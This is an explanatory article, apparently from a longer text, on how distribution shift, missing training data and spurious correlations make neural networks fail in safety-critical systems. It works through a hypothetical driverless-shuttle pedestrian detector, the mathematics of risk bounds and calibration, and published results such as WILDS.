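# How distribution shift, missing data and spurious correlations make neural networks fail in safety-critical systems

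## What a neural network learns from data, and what safety-critical use demands

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as the label "pedestrian", through a long chain of arithmetic. The arithmetic depends on numbers called weights. A large network has millions or billions of them, and a training procedure sets them automatically from examples. Neural networks now spot obstacles for cars and read scans in hospitals, where a wrong output can injure or kill. Some fail there after doing very well in tests, often because of the examples they were trained on. The data they encounter in use may differ from the training data, the training data may lack a kind of case, or the network may have learned to rely on a cue that only happened to accompany the right answer. Engineers often respond by retraining the network on more data, which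 can spoil behaviour that was correct.

In a hypothetical example, a town's engineers are building a pedestrian detector for a small driverless shuttle bus. They drive around with a camera, cut 200,000 small pictures out of the footage and pay people to label each one "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian".

### Training lowers an average

Training begins with random weights, so the first outputs are guesses. The procedure takes a handful of pictures, compares the outputs with the labels and computes a loss, a number that is large for a badly wrong output and near zero for a right one. It then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would lower the loss, shifts all the weights accordingly, and goes on to the next handful. Over many thousands of such steps it drives down this quantity:

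$$\hat{R}(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the i-th picture, $y_i$ its label, $f_w(x_i)$ the output of the network with weights $w$, $\ell$ the loss, and $n$ the number of examples. In statistics, *empirical risk minimisation* means searching for the weights with the lowest average loss. "Risk" is the expected loss on a new case, which is what the town cares about. Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024), in lecture notes from Georgia Tech, define it for a classifier as the probability of a wrong label, and note that nobody can compute it without knowing the probability distribution the cases come from. Training therefore minimises the average loss over the examples, the "empirical" risk, instead.

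The formula already shows much of what goes wrong later. The sum has one term for each example, so a situation that nobody photographed contributes nothing. Every term has the same weight, so if wheelchair users appear in 1,000 of the 200,000 pictures, the network can fail on all of them and its error rate rises by only half a percentage point. The loss also depends only on the network's output, not on which features of the picture produced it. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US National Academies report, lists all three weaknesses among the reasons why vision systems err: gaps in the data, a tendency to favour common cases, and reliance on accidental cues.

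### What a good test score guarantees

A network with enough weights can memorise its training pictures, so a low training loss is poor evidence of how well it will do on new ones. Engineers therefore divide their labelled data into three sets. They use the *training set* in the formula above, and the *validation set* to make decisions that the formula leaves open, such as how large to make the network or when to stop training. They keep the *test set* aside until the end, for the final evaluation. The validation set cannot also serve for that evaluation because, as teaching slides from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute explain, repeated choices can fit the settings to its peculiarities too. Slides from the University of British Columbia call the ban on letting test data influence training in any way the "golden rule".

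Tan and Le (2019) roughly followed this routine in *EfficientNet* with a family of networks for ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. They set aside 25,000 of the training images to decide when to stop training, measured accuracy on the benchmark's validation set, and then submitted predictions for 100,000 test images to the benchmark's website. Their largest network labelled 84.26 percent of the validation images and 84.33 percent of the test images correctly. In theory, accuracies should be this close when both sets come from the same source.

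The theory assumes that the data are *independent and identically distributed*. This means that every training picture, every test picture and every scene the shuttle will ever meet is drawn from the same unchanging distribution, and no draw affects another. Real data do not fully satisfy either part of this assumption. Successive video frames are nearly identical, so 10,000 frames from one drive carry much less information than 10,000 from separate streets. An engineer who splits video frames at random into training and test sets will also put near-duplicates of training pictures into the test set.

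Where the assumption does hold, the guarantee is exact. Suppose the engineers finish the network, then test it on $n$ fresh draws and observe an error rate $\hat{R}_{\text{test}}$. A result called Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of test set,

$$R \;\le\; \hat{R}_{\text{test}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $R$ is the true error rate on the urn. Notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison work out the margin for 95 percent confidence: 0.12 with 100 examples, 0.04 with 1,000 and 0.01 with 10,000. If the shuttle's detector errs on 2 percent of 10,000 test pictures, the engineers may conclude with 95 percent confidence that it will err on no more than about 3.2 percent of further pictures from the urn.

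This guarantee is useful but narrow. It concerns an average, so the detector may still miss every wheelchair user. It applies to a network fixed beforehand, and no longer holds if the engineers try twenty networks and keep whichever does best on the test set. Most importantly, it covers only one distribution of pictures. If the pictures start coming from a different one, the inequality gives no margin at all. The National Academies likewise note that statistical guarantees exist but rest on assumptions "that are violated in practice". One of their examples is a racing drone whose controller had learned by trial and error and which beat the Swiss champion by half a second. They report that after a small change to the track, human champions easily outflew it.

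### Safety-critical systems and their stated limits

A *safety-critical system* is an engineered system whose failure or malfunction can physically harm people, property or the environment. Examples include aircraft controls, ventilators, railway signals and reactor shutdown systems. Engineers define risk as a combination of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and they consider a system safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates. Society now tolerates very little risk in commercial jet aviation. The National Academies quote a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights for 2022, or about one fatal accident every 25,000 years for a person who flies every day.

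Engineers reach such figures partly by writing down what each component must do and checking that it does so. According to the National Academies, training examples take the place of this written specification for a learned component, and they are always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible image.

They also reach them by restricting use. The *operational design domain* of a system is the set of stated conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which its makers intend it to work. For the shuttle it might be the streets of one town, below 30 km/h, by day and in the evening, without snow. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla, Pai and colleagues, 2023) reports that developers of road vehicles usually define the domain through scenarios, and proposes defining it for aircraft through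 the parameters of the data. With either method, the training data may not cover the whole domain, so a shuttle can be well inside its stated limits and still meet conditions far from anything in its training set. The National Academies at one point describe the operational domain as "the domain covered by training data", but elsewhere they warn that training data may fail to cover the domain, which makes sense only if the two are separate.

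*Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) quotes the committee's chair, George Pappas, as saying that safety engineers narrow the domain until they reach the required performance, while machine-learning researchers want one model that generalises everywhere. Thomas Dietterich, another member, added that his fellow machine-learning researchers have mostly looked at average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case.

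### Ninety-seven percent, and one in a billion

The National Academies compare 97.0 percent accuracy on ImageNet with an error rate of $10^{-9}$, or one in a billion, which is a common baseline for safety-critical systems. They conclude that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close the gap. Another chapter of their report uses 95 percent instead of 97.0 percent. The report covers what was known at the end of 2024. The New Lines Institute (2026), a think tank, has since repeated this conclusion, citing the National Academies and adding that higher benchmark scores had not brought matching gains in real-world reliability.

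The numerical comparison is shaky, though, because the two numbers have different units. The 97.0 percent is the share of photographs for which the right label was among the five best guesses of Tan and Le's largest network. With a single guess, the figure is 84.3 percent, which is more relevant to a shuttle because it must either brake or not.

The committee gives its one-in-a-billion figure without a unit. In aviation, the unit is *per flight hour, for each kind of catastrophic failure*. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on certifying large aeroplanes, explains where the figure came from. In the 1960s, during work on Concorde, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They guessed that a tenth of these came from faults in the aircraft's systems, which allowed system faults a rate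 of $10^{-7}$ per hour. Later they assumed that an aeroplane has at most a hundred distinct system failures that could destroy it, and gave each an equal share of that rate, $10^{-9}$ per hour. The FAA adds that the figure is not a target for accident rates, that meeting it is not enough for approval, and that no single failure may lead to catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

Converting errors per picture into catastrophes per hour requires facts about the whole vehicle. Suppose the shuttle's detector processes ten pictures a second, or 36,000 an hour, and gets 2 percent wrong. Nearly all of those 720 hourly errors are harmless, such as a false alarm lasting a tenth of a second, or a person on the pavement missed in one picture and found in the next. To stay within one catastrophe per billion hours, the rest of the shuttle would have to keep all but one in 720 billion wrong pictures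 from ending in disaster. Repeated pictures cannot be relied on to correct a miss, because a person whom the network fails to recognise in one picture will probably look much the same in the next four. The probability of five misses in a row is therefore likely to be higher than the roughly three in a billion that independent 2 percent chances would give. A second network trained on the same pictures may well miss the same person.

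Testing would also take too long. To show with 95 percent confidence that a failure rate is below one in a billion per hour, engineers would need about three billion independent hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous driving by one shuttle. So the committee's conclusion holds despite its imprecise units. The committee proposes designing the system to tolerate an unreliable component, with extra sensors such as radar, checks that catch faults, and uncertainty estimates that determine when the vehicle slows down. How well this works depends on how well engineers understand the ways the network fails.

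### Three explanations for one missed pedestrian

Suppose the detector scores 98 percent, the shuttle enters service, and one evening the shuttle drives towards a person the detector has missed. This failure could have quite different causes.

*Was the case in the data?* Perhaps the engineers filmed only during office hours in summer, and the person is in a wheelchair at dusk. The stated limits include evenings, but no training picture resembles this one. This is a *coverage gap*, a kind of case that can occur in use but is absent, or nearly absent, from the training data. The test pictures came from the same footage, so they have the same gap, and the score of 98 percent was accurate only for the conditions that were filmed. Counting the training pictures of wheelchair users at dusk would reveal the problem.

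A pedestrian detector can learn the wrong cue even from footage of thousands of similar people if nearly all of them are on zebra crossings. White stripes then predict the label almost as well as a human outline does, and a network that relies on them can reach a low loss. The association between stripes and pedestrians is a *spurious correlation*, one that holds in the training data but not reliably in use, and a learned rule that relies on it is a *shortcut*. This shortcut fails when someone steps out between parked cars. To detect it, engineers would have to paste the same person onto plain asphalt and see whether the output changes, because counting images would not reveal the problem.

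Perhaps the first version of the detector would have found this person, a small child, and a later change caused the miss. The engineers added wheelchair pictures and retrained the network, and its accuracy on the same 10,000 test pictures rose from 98.0 to 98.4 percent. The new version corrected 90 errors but made 50 new ones, many of them on pictures of children, for a net gain of 40. The engineers could have found these new errors before release only by comparing the two versions picture by picture.

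These causes of failure can also combine, and fixing one can make another worse. If the engineers photographed wheelchair users at dusk and, for convenience, did so only at zebra crossings, the new pictures would fill the gap in the training data but also strengthen the network's reliance on crossings to detect pedestrians.

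## Distribution shift: when deployment data differ from training data

The error guarantee for the shuttle's detector covers only pictures from the same distribution as the test set. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the probability distribution of the training data and that of the data the system receives in deployment. A shift can occur without any new kind of data, for example if the town runs the shuttle more often after dark.

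### Which part of the distribution changes

For a picture $x$ with label $y$, the joint distribution $p(x,y)$ gives the probability of each combination, and it factors in two ways:

$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$$

The first product is the probability of a picture times the probability of a label given that picture. The second is the probability of a label times the probability of a picture given that label. The usual names for shifts depend on which factor changes while the other stays fixed.

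In *covariate shift*, $p(x)$ changes but $p(y\mid x)$ does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. Vibration from a worn camera mount can also cause covariate shift. In medicine, a hospital may stain its tissue slides differently from the hospitals that supplied the training data. *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts* (Sikar and Garcez, 2024) describes a test of a steering network on brightened frames from a driving simulator. With colour values on a scale from 0 to 255, the network could barely follow the correct steering angle after an increase of 80, and it was no longer steering after an increase of 120. The frames were recorded, so steering errors did not lead the car to less familiar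 views, as they would on a road.

In *label shift*, $p(y)$ changes but $p(x\mid y)$ does not. On a new route past a school, the shuttle meets more pedestrians, but they look like those in the training data. Label shift can also make a medical network's alarms much less reliable. Suppose a network flags 90 percent of diseased patients and 5 percent of healthy ones. Among 1,000 hospital patients, 300 of them diseased, it raises 270 correct alarms and 35 false ones. Among 1,000 people at a screening clinic, 10 of them diseased, it raises 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones. Most alarms at the clinic are therefore false, and a doctor who has learned to trust them in the hospital should not trust them there.

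In *concept shift*, $p(y\mid x)$ changes. A new traffic rule might require drivers to give way to people waiting at the kerb, so the correct response to the same image would change from driving on to braking. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) notes that many shifts in medicine are of this type, for instance when doctors redefine a diagnosis.

*Semantic shift* occurs when deployment data contain a class that the training labels did not include. For example, electric scooters may appear in a town where the detector was trained to recognize only pedestrians, cyclists and cars, or chest X-rays may show disease from a new virus when the network can only sort them into older diseases. Terminology varies, and Hodge and colleagues use "semantic shift" as a heading for both label shift and concept shift. They illustrate label shift with a new class.

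Scooters are also hard to classify, because the type of shift depends on how the engineers label the riders, even though the street is the same. If riders get their own label, the town has a semantic shift. If they count as pedestrians, the set of labels stays the same and only the pictures are new, so it is a covariate shift. Label shift is also hard to separate from the other types, because it changes $p(y\mid x)$ too. For example, the same faint shadow on an X-ray is more likely to be disease in the hospital than at the clinic. The types are therefore assumptions about what has stayed fixed, and each correction method depends on one of these assumptions.

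### A worse average from an unchanged network

Suppose the shuttle's detector gets 1 percent of daytime pictures wrong and 10 percent of night pictures. If 5 percent of pictures come from the night, the average error is

$$0.95\times 1\% + 0.05\times 10\% = 1.45\%.$$

If the town then extends the evening service and half the pictures are taken at night, the average error is 5.5 percent, even though the network is unchanged and no worse at either kind of scene. Cheng, Ruess and Theodorou (2023) point out in *Safety Performance of Neural Networks in the Presence of Covariate Shift* that safety performance can change even when every input in operation resembles the training data. A monitor that checks pictures one at a time for anything unusual could miss this shift.

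The engineers can correct the estimate without new labels if they know how the proportions have changed. Let $p(x)$ be the old distribution of pictures, $q(x)$ the new one and $\ell(x,y)$ the loss. Under covariate shift $p(y\mid x)$ is the same in both, so

$$\sum_{x,y} q(x)\,p(y\mid x)\,\ell(x,y)=\sum_{x,y} p(x)\,p(y\mid x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(x,y).$$

The left side is the expected loss in the new conditions. The right side is an average over the old conditions that weights each picture's loss by $q(x)/p(x)$, which is called *importance weighting*.

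A test set of 10,000 old pictures would contain about 9,500 daytime pictures with 95 errors and 500 night pictures with 50 errors. Each daytime picture gets a weight of 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53, and each night picture gets a weight of 0.50/0.05, or 10. The weighted errors are then 50 for daytime and 500 for night, a total of 550 out of 10,000, or 5.5 percent, which is the correct error rate for the new mixture. The same weights can go into the training loss so that the network learns for that mixture.

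If the engineers had filmed only by day, the night weight would be 0.50 divided by zero, and there would be no night pictures to apply it to. The daytime half of the new service would contribute 0.5 percentage points of error, but the night half could contribute anything from 0 to 50 points, and the engineers could not narrow that range from their data. Five night pictures among the 10,000 would hardly help, because each would have a weight of 1,000 and a single error would move the estimate by ten percentage points.

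Even with plenty of night pictures, the weights are right only if the old night pictures look like the new ones, which they would not if the town had since switched off its street lamps. The ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ is also rarely this easy to find, since most changes in images do not depend on the time of day. Cheng and colleagues avoid estimating it. They record how strongly chosen neurons respond during operation, remove as few pictures as possible from the test set to give the rest a similar distribution of responses, and then measure performance again on the remaining pictures. They tried this only on handwritten digits, and it has the same limit as weighting, since removing daytime pictures cannot add night pictures that the test set lacks.

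### What a mathematical bound leaves unknown

Even without weights, theory can bound a network's error on the new distribution. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes the general form of such bounds, in which the network's accuracy differs between two distributions by at most some distance between them. One such distance is *total variation*, the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any set of pictures. Night scenes went from 5 to 50 percent, so the distance is 45 percentage points. Adding this to the original error gives a bound of 46.45 percent in the new service, where the true error is 5.5 percent.

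Shai Ben-David and colleagues developed a more refined bound, which takes account of the kind of network in use:

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(S,T)+\lambda$$

Here $S$ is the source distribution, where the training data come from, and $T$ is the target distribution, where the deployment data come from. $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ are the error rates of network $h$ on each, and $\mathcal H$ is the family of networks that training could have produced. Two networks in $\mathcal H$ may disagree more or less often on the target than on the source, and the middle term is the largest such difference for any pair. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single network in $\mathcal H$ achieves.

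To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the network that achieves this lowest sum. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target is at most their disagreement rate on the source plus the middle term. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these facts gives the bound.

Engineers can measure only the source error with confidence. They can estimate the middle term without labels, but they need pictures from the target, and the term covers every pair of networks in the family, including bad ones. A large, flexible family will usually contain two networks that agree on nearly all source pictures and disagree on nearly all pictures unlike them, which pushes the term towards its maximum. To find $\lambda$, engineers would need labelled pictures from the target, and with those they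 could test the network directly. If the town changes its right-of-way rule but the streets look the same, the middle term is zero and only $\lambda$ reflects the change.

### Measured drops in WILDS

The bound says little about how much accuracy real shifts cost, so researchers have had to measure it. Koh and colleagues assembled ten datasets, WILDS, in which the shift comes from an actual application. They treat each distribution as a mixture of *domains*, such as hospitals, cameras or regions:

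$$P^{\text{train}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{train}}P_d,\qquad P^{\text{test}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{test}}P_d$$

In a *subpopulation shift*, every test domain also occurs in training and only the proportions $q_d$ change, as in the day-and-night example. In *domain generalisation*, the test domains are absent from training. Some of the datasets combine the two. Koh and colleagues trained standard networks by ordinary empirical risk minimisation, with these results, in percent:

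| Task | Shift | Measure | Without shift | With shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour in a tissue patch | New hospital | Average accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Animal species in a photo | New cameras | F1 score, all species equal | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Wheat heads in a field | New countries | Average accuracy | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Land use from satellite | Later years | Accuracy in worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
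| Toxic online comments | Worst demographic group | Accuracy (overall average without shift) | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Code completion | New code repositories | Accuracy on class and method names | 75.4 | 67.9 |

All ten datasets showed a drop, but Koh and colleagues had picked them for that reason, so WILDS does not measure how often a shift does harm. They also report on datasets they left out, including one from BDD100K, a collection of driving images. The task was to state which of nine kinds of object, such as pedestrians and traffic lights, appear in an image. Accuracy was 87.1 percent on mixed images and 89.7 percent on images taken outside daytime. Moving from New York to California lowered accuracy by one percentage point. Other researchers had found that networks do worse at night on the same collection when they must locate objects. Koh and colleagues suspect that the results differ because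 recognising tail lights is easier than drawing an accurate box around a dark car. It probably also helped that about half the training images were taken outside daytime.

Part of a drop in performance may also come from harder test data. Wheat grows more densely in some countries, and a network would miss more heads there even if it had trained on local pictures. For wheat and land use, Koh and colleagues therefore compared two networks on the same test data, only one of which had trained on data from some of the new domains. The tumour figures lack this control, because 93.2 percent is the accuracy on other patches from the training hospitals.

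Shifts can also compound. In the satellite data, accuracy differed between regions only on images from later years. A detector that passes separate tests at night and in rain may still perform badly on a rainy night.

In 2021, Koh and colleagues tried three training methods that use domain labels to make networks more robust. On the tumour task, all three did worse on average than ordinary training, with accuracies of 59.5, 64.2 and 68.4 percent. Labels showing which hospital each slide came from were not enough to make these methods work well on slides from a new hospital. The methods clearly helped only on toxic comments, where the best one raised accuracy on the worst group from 56.0 to 70.0 percent by training to reduce the highest loss of any group.

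### Confidence goes wrong as well

A less accurate detector would be easier to live with if its confidence fell along with its accuracy, because the shuttle could slow down whenever confidence was low. A network is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right: of all pictures it labels with 80 percent confidence, it should get 80 percent right. The usual measure, *expected calibration error*, sorts $N$ predictions into groups $B_s$ by confidence and averages the gaps:

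$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{s}\frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_s)-\text{confidence}(B_s)\big|$$

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured calibration error on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, another benchmark of labelled photographs. They distorted the test pictures in 16 ways, such as blur, at five intensities each, and compared plain networks with several remedies. *Temperature scaling* divides the network's raw scores by a single number, chosen so that confidence fits accuracy on validation data. An *ensemble* averages the outputs of several networks that start from different random weights; the study used ten. The table gives the median calibration error over all distorted test sets, and the upper quartile, which a quarter of them exceeded.

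| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted and mildly distorted photographs but lost much of its benefit as the distortion grew. On a third dataset, of clicks on advertisements, it raised the median error from 0.097 to 0.113. Ensembles did best on both photograph benchmarks, with five networks giving most of the gain, but their calibration also worsened as the shift grew.

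Temperature scaling fails under distribution shift because it corrects the amount of overconfidence found in the validation data, and the shift changes that amount. More recent networks have the same problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested broadly pretrained networks on satellite images with artificial cloud added. Under heavy cloud, one network's calibration error was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after. An error of 0.4 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 40 percentage points on average, so a rule such as "slow down below 70 percent confidence" would be close to useless.

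### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues found that a model's test score is often a good guide to its performance after a shift, even though performance can drop, as it did in WILDS. For each of a range of shifts, they trained many models on the same source data, varying the architecture, settings, amount of data and length of training. They trained more than 3,000 models in all and plotted each one's accuracy on source data against its accuracy on target data.

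For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line after Miller and colleagues rescaled both axes with the *probit* transform $\Phi^{-1}$, which converts a percentage into the matching position on a bell curve. The fit, measured by $R^2$ (1 for a perfect line), was 0.997 for 1,060 models on a re-collected version of CIFAR-10, 0.996 for 219 models on a re-collected ImageNet, and 0.984 for 162 models on the satellite images of WILDS. Older methods such as nearest neighbours lay on the same line as neural networks. The line ran below the diagonal, so every model lost accuracy, but by a predictable amount.

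Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line can arise. Two classes form round clouds of points in a space of $d$ dimensions. The shift moves the clouds closer together by a factor $\alpha$, widens them by a factor $\gamma$, and also displaces them in a random direction. For a classifier that separates the classes with a flat boundary,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{T})\approx\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{S}),$$

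with an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$. In many dimensions a random direction is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to whatever direction the classifier relies on, so the displacement hardly matters. The derivation requires the direction of the shift to be independent of what the classifier has learned. If a network relies on zebra crossings and the shuttle moves to a town with few of them, that assumption is false.

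The pattern can fail badly, as it does on the tumour data in WILDS. Among models with 95 percent accuracy on the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50 percent, which is chance, to 95 percent. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. This is a case of *underspecification*, in which training yields many networks that score equally on held-out data but behave differently in use. The linear fit was also poor when random noise was added to CIFAR-10 pictures, with an $R^2$ of 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same statistical structure as the pictures, $R^2$ rose to 0.93, in keeping with their model.

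Accuracy on the target data can even fall as accuracy on the source data rises. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was correlated with the label, and corrupted the labels with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that had fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher source accuracy tended to have lower target accuracy. The relation was positive without the corruption, and remained positive but weaker when training stopped before the networks had memorised every label.

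Their explanation is that a network can memorise a wrong label only by using some irrelevant detail of the picture, since nothing relevant supports the label. After many such pictures, the output depends slightly on many irrelevant details. These barely affect accuracy on the source data, but a shift can push many of them in a harmful direction together. For linear classifiers, Sanyal and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the probability of error on a shifted case is at least $1-e^{-\Gamma}$, where $\Gamma$ grows with the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses. More data can make this worse because, if the rate of wrong labels stays fixed, the network has more of them to memorise.

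The reversal is probably rare in safety-critical work, because a careful engineering team would not tolerate corruption of anywhere near half the labels, and in a similar experiment with coloured digits the relation stayed positive at low noise. The scatter among the tumour models is more worrying because it arose without anyone deliberately corrupting the labels.

### Does a better test score make a network robust?

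Miller and colleagues say that when models' accuracies before and after a shift fall on a straight line, improving ordinary accuracy reliably improves accuracy after the shift, though they leave open whether this is the best way to improve it. Engineers who pursued only ordinary accuracy for the shuttle and expected robustness to follow would have to assume that its next shift has such a line, and that the line slopes upwards. The first assumption fails for the tumour slides, and the second fails when models memorise label noise.

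They could check by plotting their own models, but the plot needs labelled pictures from the new conditions, which they don't have before the shift happens. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) partly solves this problem by using the rate at which pairs of networks agree with each other. This rate also tends to follow a line, which is close to the accuracy line when the accuracy trend is strong. Measuring agreement requires pictures from the new conditions, but no labels.

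Even when source and target accuracy fall perfectly on a line, raising source accuracy may not make a network accurate enough on the target. With $\alpha/\gamma=0.7$, a value from one of Miller and colleagues' simulations, a network with 95 percent accuracy on the source has 87.5 percent on the target, and one with 99 percent has 94.8. The second network is still more accurate after the shift, but its errors increase about fivefold, compared with two and a half times for the first. To reach 99 percent on the target, a network would need about 99.96 percent on the source. Most of these lines also describe average accuracy, so a detector could improve on both source and target while getting worse at detecting wheelchair users.

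### Whether broad pretraining helps

A network can depart from the line if it has learned from data beyond the task's own training set. In *pretraining*, engineers train a network on a large general dataset before adapting it to the task with the task's own data, which is called *fine-tuning*. In Miller and colleagues' experiments, networks pretrained on ImageNet usually scored higher on both source and target data. On re-collected CIFAR-10 and satellite images, however, they stayed on the same line as networks trained from scratch, so they were no more robust than expected from their higher test scores. On wildlife photographs they followed a different line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that this is because ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which helps when a new camera photographs animals from an unfamiliar angle, whereas satellite images are all taken from directly overhead.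 On the tumour slides, ImageNet pretraining did not make accuracy at the new hospital any more predictable.

If the conjecture is right, the pretraining data must contain the kind of variation that the shift will bring, and breadth alone is not enough.

More recent results favour broad pretraining for calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, including new mammography scanners, new hospitals for chest X-rays and different tissue stains. Some models started from random weights and others from *foundation models*, networks with very broad pretraining. Those that started from foundation models were consistently better calibrated before and after the shift, and ensembles of them were the best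 calibrated. For single networks, including a few unrelated pictures of textures when correcting the confidence helped. Improving calibration under shift often worsened it on familiar data.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) likewise found that, on hard photographs, calibration held up in current networks but deteriorated in older ones. On a re-collected ImageNet, the current networks had lower calibration error than on the original test set. Calibration error can fall without any gain in robust accuracy. Suppose a network is right on 90 percent of familiar pictures but only 80 percent confident. If a shift lowers its accuracy to 80 percent and its confidence stays the same, its calibration error falls to zero even though its error rate doubles.

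## Missing training data: rare, excluded and unimagined cases

A network can encounter something new without any distribution shift. Even if the shuttle's town stayed exactly as it was during filming, and the engineers picked their pictures at random from everything the shuttle would ever encounter, the training data could still have coverage gaps, because every sample is finite. Simple probability shows how large these gaps are likely to be.

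### How much a random sample misses

Suppose one scene in 100,000 contains a particular hazard, say a mattress lying in the road. A random scene lacks the mattress with probability $1-p$, where $p=0.00001$, so $n$ independent scenes all lack it with probability

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-np}.$$

The probability of collecting no scenes with a mattress is 0.37 for 100,000 scenes and 0.05 for 300,000. Engineers who collect 100,000 scenes and do find a mattress will usually have only one or two examples.

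The formula also works backwards. Suppose a hazard never turned up in $n$ scenes, and the engineers want to know how common it could still be. They look for the value of $p$ at which such a sample would have a probability of only 0.05:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}=\frac{2.996}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this 95 percent limit the *rule of three*, and the earlier figure of three billion failure-free hours comes from it. If the shuttle's 200,000 pictures are treated as independent, the limit is about one in 67,000. A shuttle that encounters 2,000 separate scenes a day could therefore meet the missing hazard about once a month, and a fleet of 30 could meet it nearly every day.

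The rule applies to a single hazard chosen in advance, but roads have many kinds of hazard. Suppose there are 1,000 unrelated kinds, each present in one scene in 100,000. A sample of 100,000 scenes will miss about 368 of them. The chance that the next scene contains one of those 368 is about 0.37 percent, so the shuttle would meet about seven such scenes a day.

In practice nobody can count the kinds that are missing. The *Good–Turing estimate* gets round this by counting the kinds that turned up exactly once, $N_1$:

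$$P(\text{next scene is of an unseen kind})\approx\frac{N_1}{n}$$

Alan Turing devised this estimate while breaking codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. If one scene is removed from the collection, the rest contain no other scene of its kind exactly when that kind appeared only once. So $N_1/n$ is the share of scenes that would have been new to a collection of all the others, and the next scene on the road is about as likely to be new. In the example with 1,000 hazards, about 368 kinds should appear exactly once, which gives the correct answer of 0.37 percent.

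The estimate depends on what the engineers count as a kind. If they count a mattress in the rain and a mattress in the sun as different kinds, more kinds will appear only once, and if every detail matters, each picture is unique and the estimate is 100 percent. Counting video frames rather than encounters makes the estimate too low, because a mattress that the camera passed once may fill 40 successive frames and so not be counted as a kind seen only once. The engineers would also learn only that one scene in 270 will be new to the network, not what will be in it.

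The number of kinds of scene also multiplies when conditions combine. If ten factors, such as light, weather and type of road, describe each scene, and each factor has four possible values, there are $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, combinations. The shuttle's 200,000 pictures can cover at most 19 percent of them. Pairs of conditions are much easier to cover. Ten factors form 45 pairs with 16 combinations each, or 720 in all. If all values were equally common, each of the 720 would appear in about 12,500 pictures.

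A network can generalise to combinations missing from its training data, but this can fail when two changes coincide, as the satellite images in WILDS showed. Some values are also much rarer than others. Wheelchair users, for example, appear in 0.5 percent of the shuttle's pictures. If the engineers had filmed in all conditions, with 5 percent of pictures taken at dusk and 5 percent in rain, they could expect 2.5 pictures of a wheelchair user in the rain at dusk, assuming the three were independent.

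### Why more of the same data may not help

Random collection will eventually include a rare case, but never one that the collection method excludes. The shuttle's engineers filmed during office hours in summer, and another million pictures taken the same way would include no winter evenings. Some exclusions are harder to notice. A filter that deletes blurred pictures will also delete many taken in fog or smoke. A safety driver who takes over whenever a scene looks dangerous prevents the car from recording how the scene would have developed. The rule of three gives no assurance about an excluded hazard, because the hazard cannot appear in the collected data but can occur in use. This difference between the collected data and the conditions of use is also a distribution shift.

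Other cases are hard to see because their label is too broad. A *hidden subclass* is a distinct kind of case that shares its label with more common kinds. Suppose 60,000 of the shuttle's pictures have the label "pedestrian", and 120 of these show someone pushing a bicycle. A count of the labels would not reveal the shortage, and a network that missed all 120 would have barely lower average accuracy. To find the gap, someone must first think to record whether a pedestrian is pushing a bicycle. Chest X-rays can have the same problem when one disease label covers both treated and untreated patients.

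The label scheme may also lack a category for some cases, as with the electric scooters mentioned earlier. The footage might contain hundreds of scooter riders, all marked "no pedestrian". Adding more footage with the same labels would make the problem worse, because each new example would further train the network to treat riders as background. The engineers would have to change the labels.

### Why the network answers anyway

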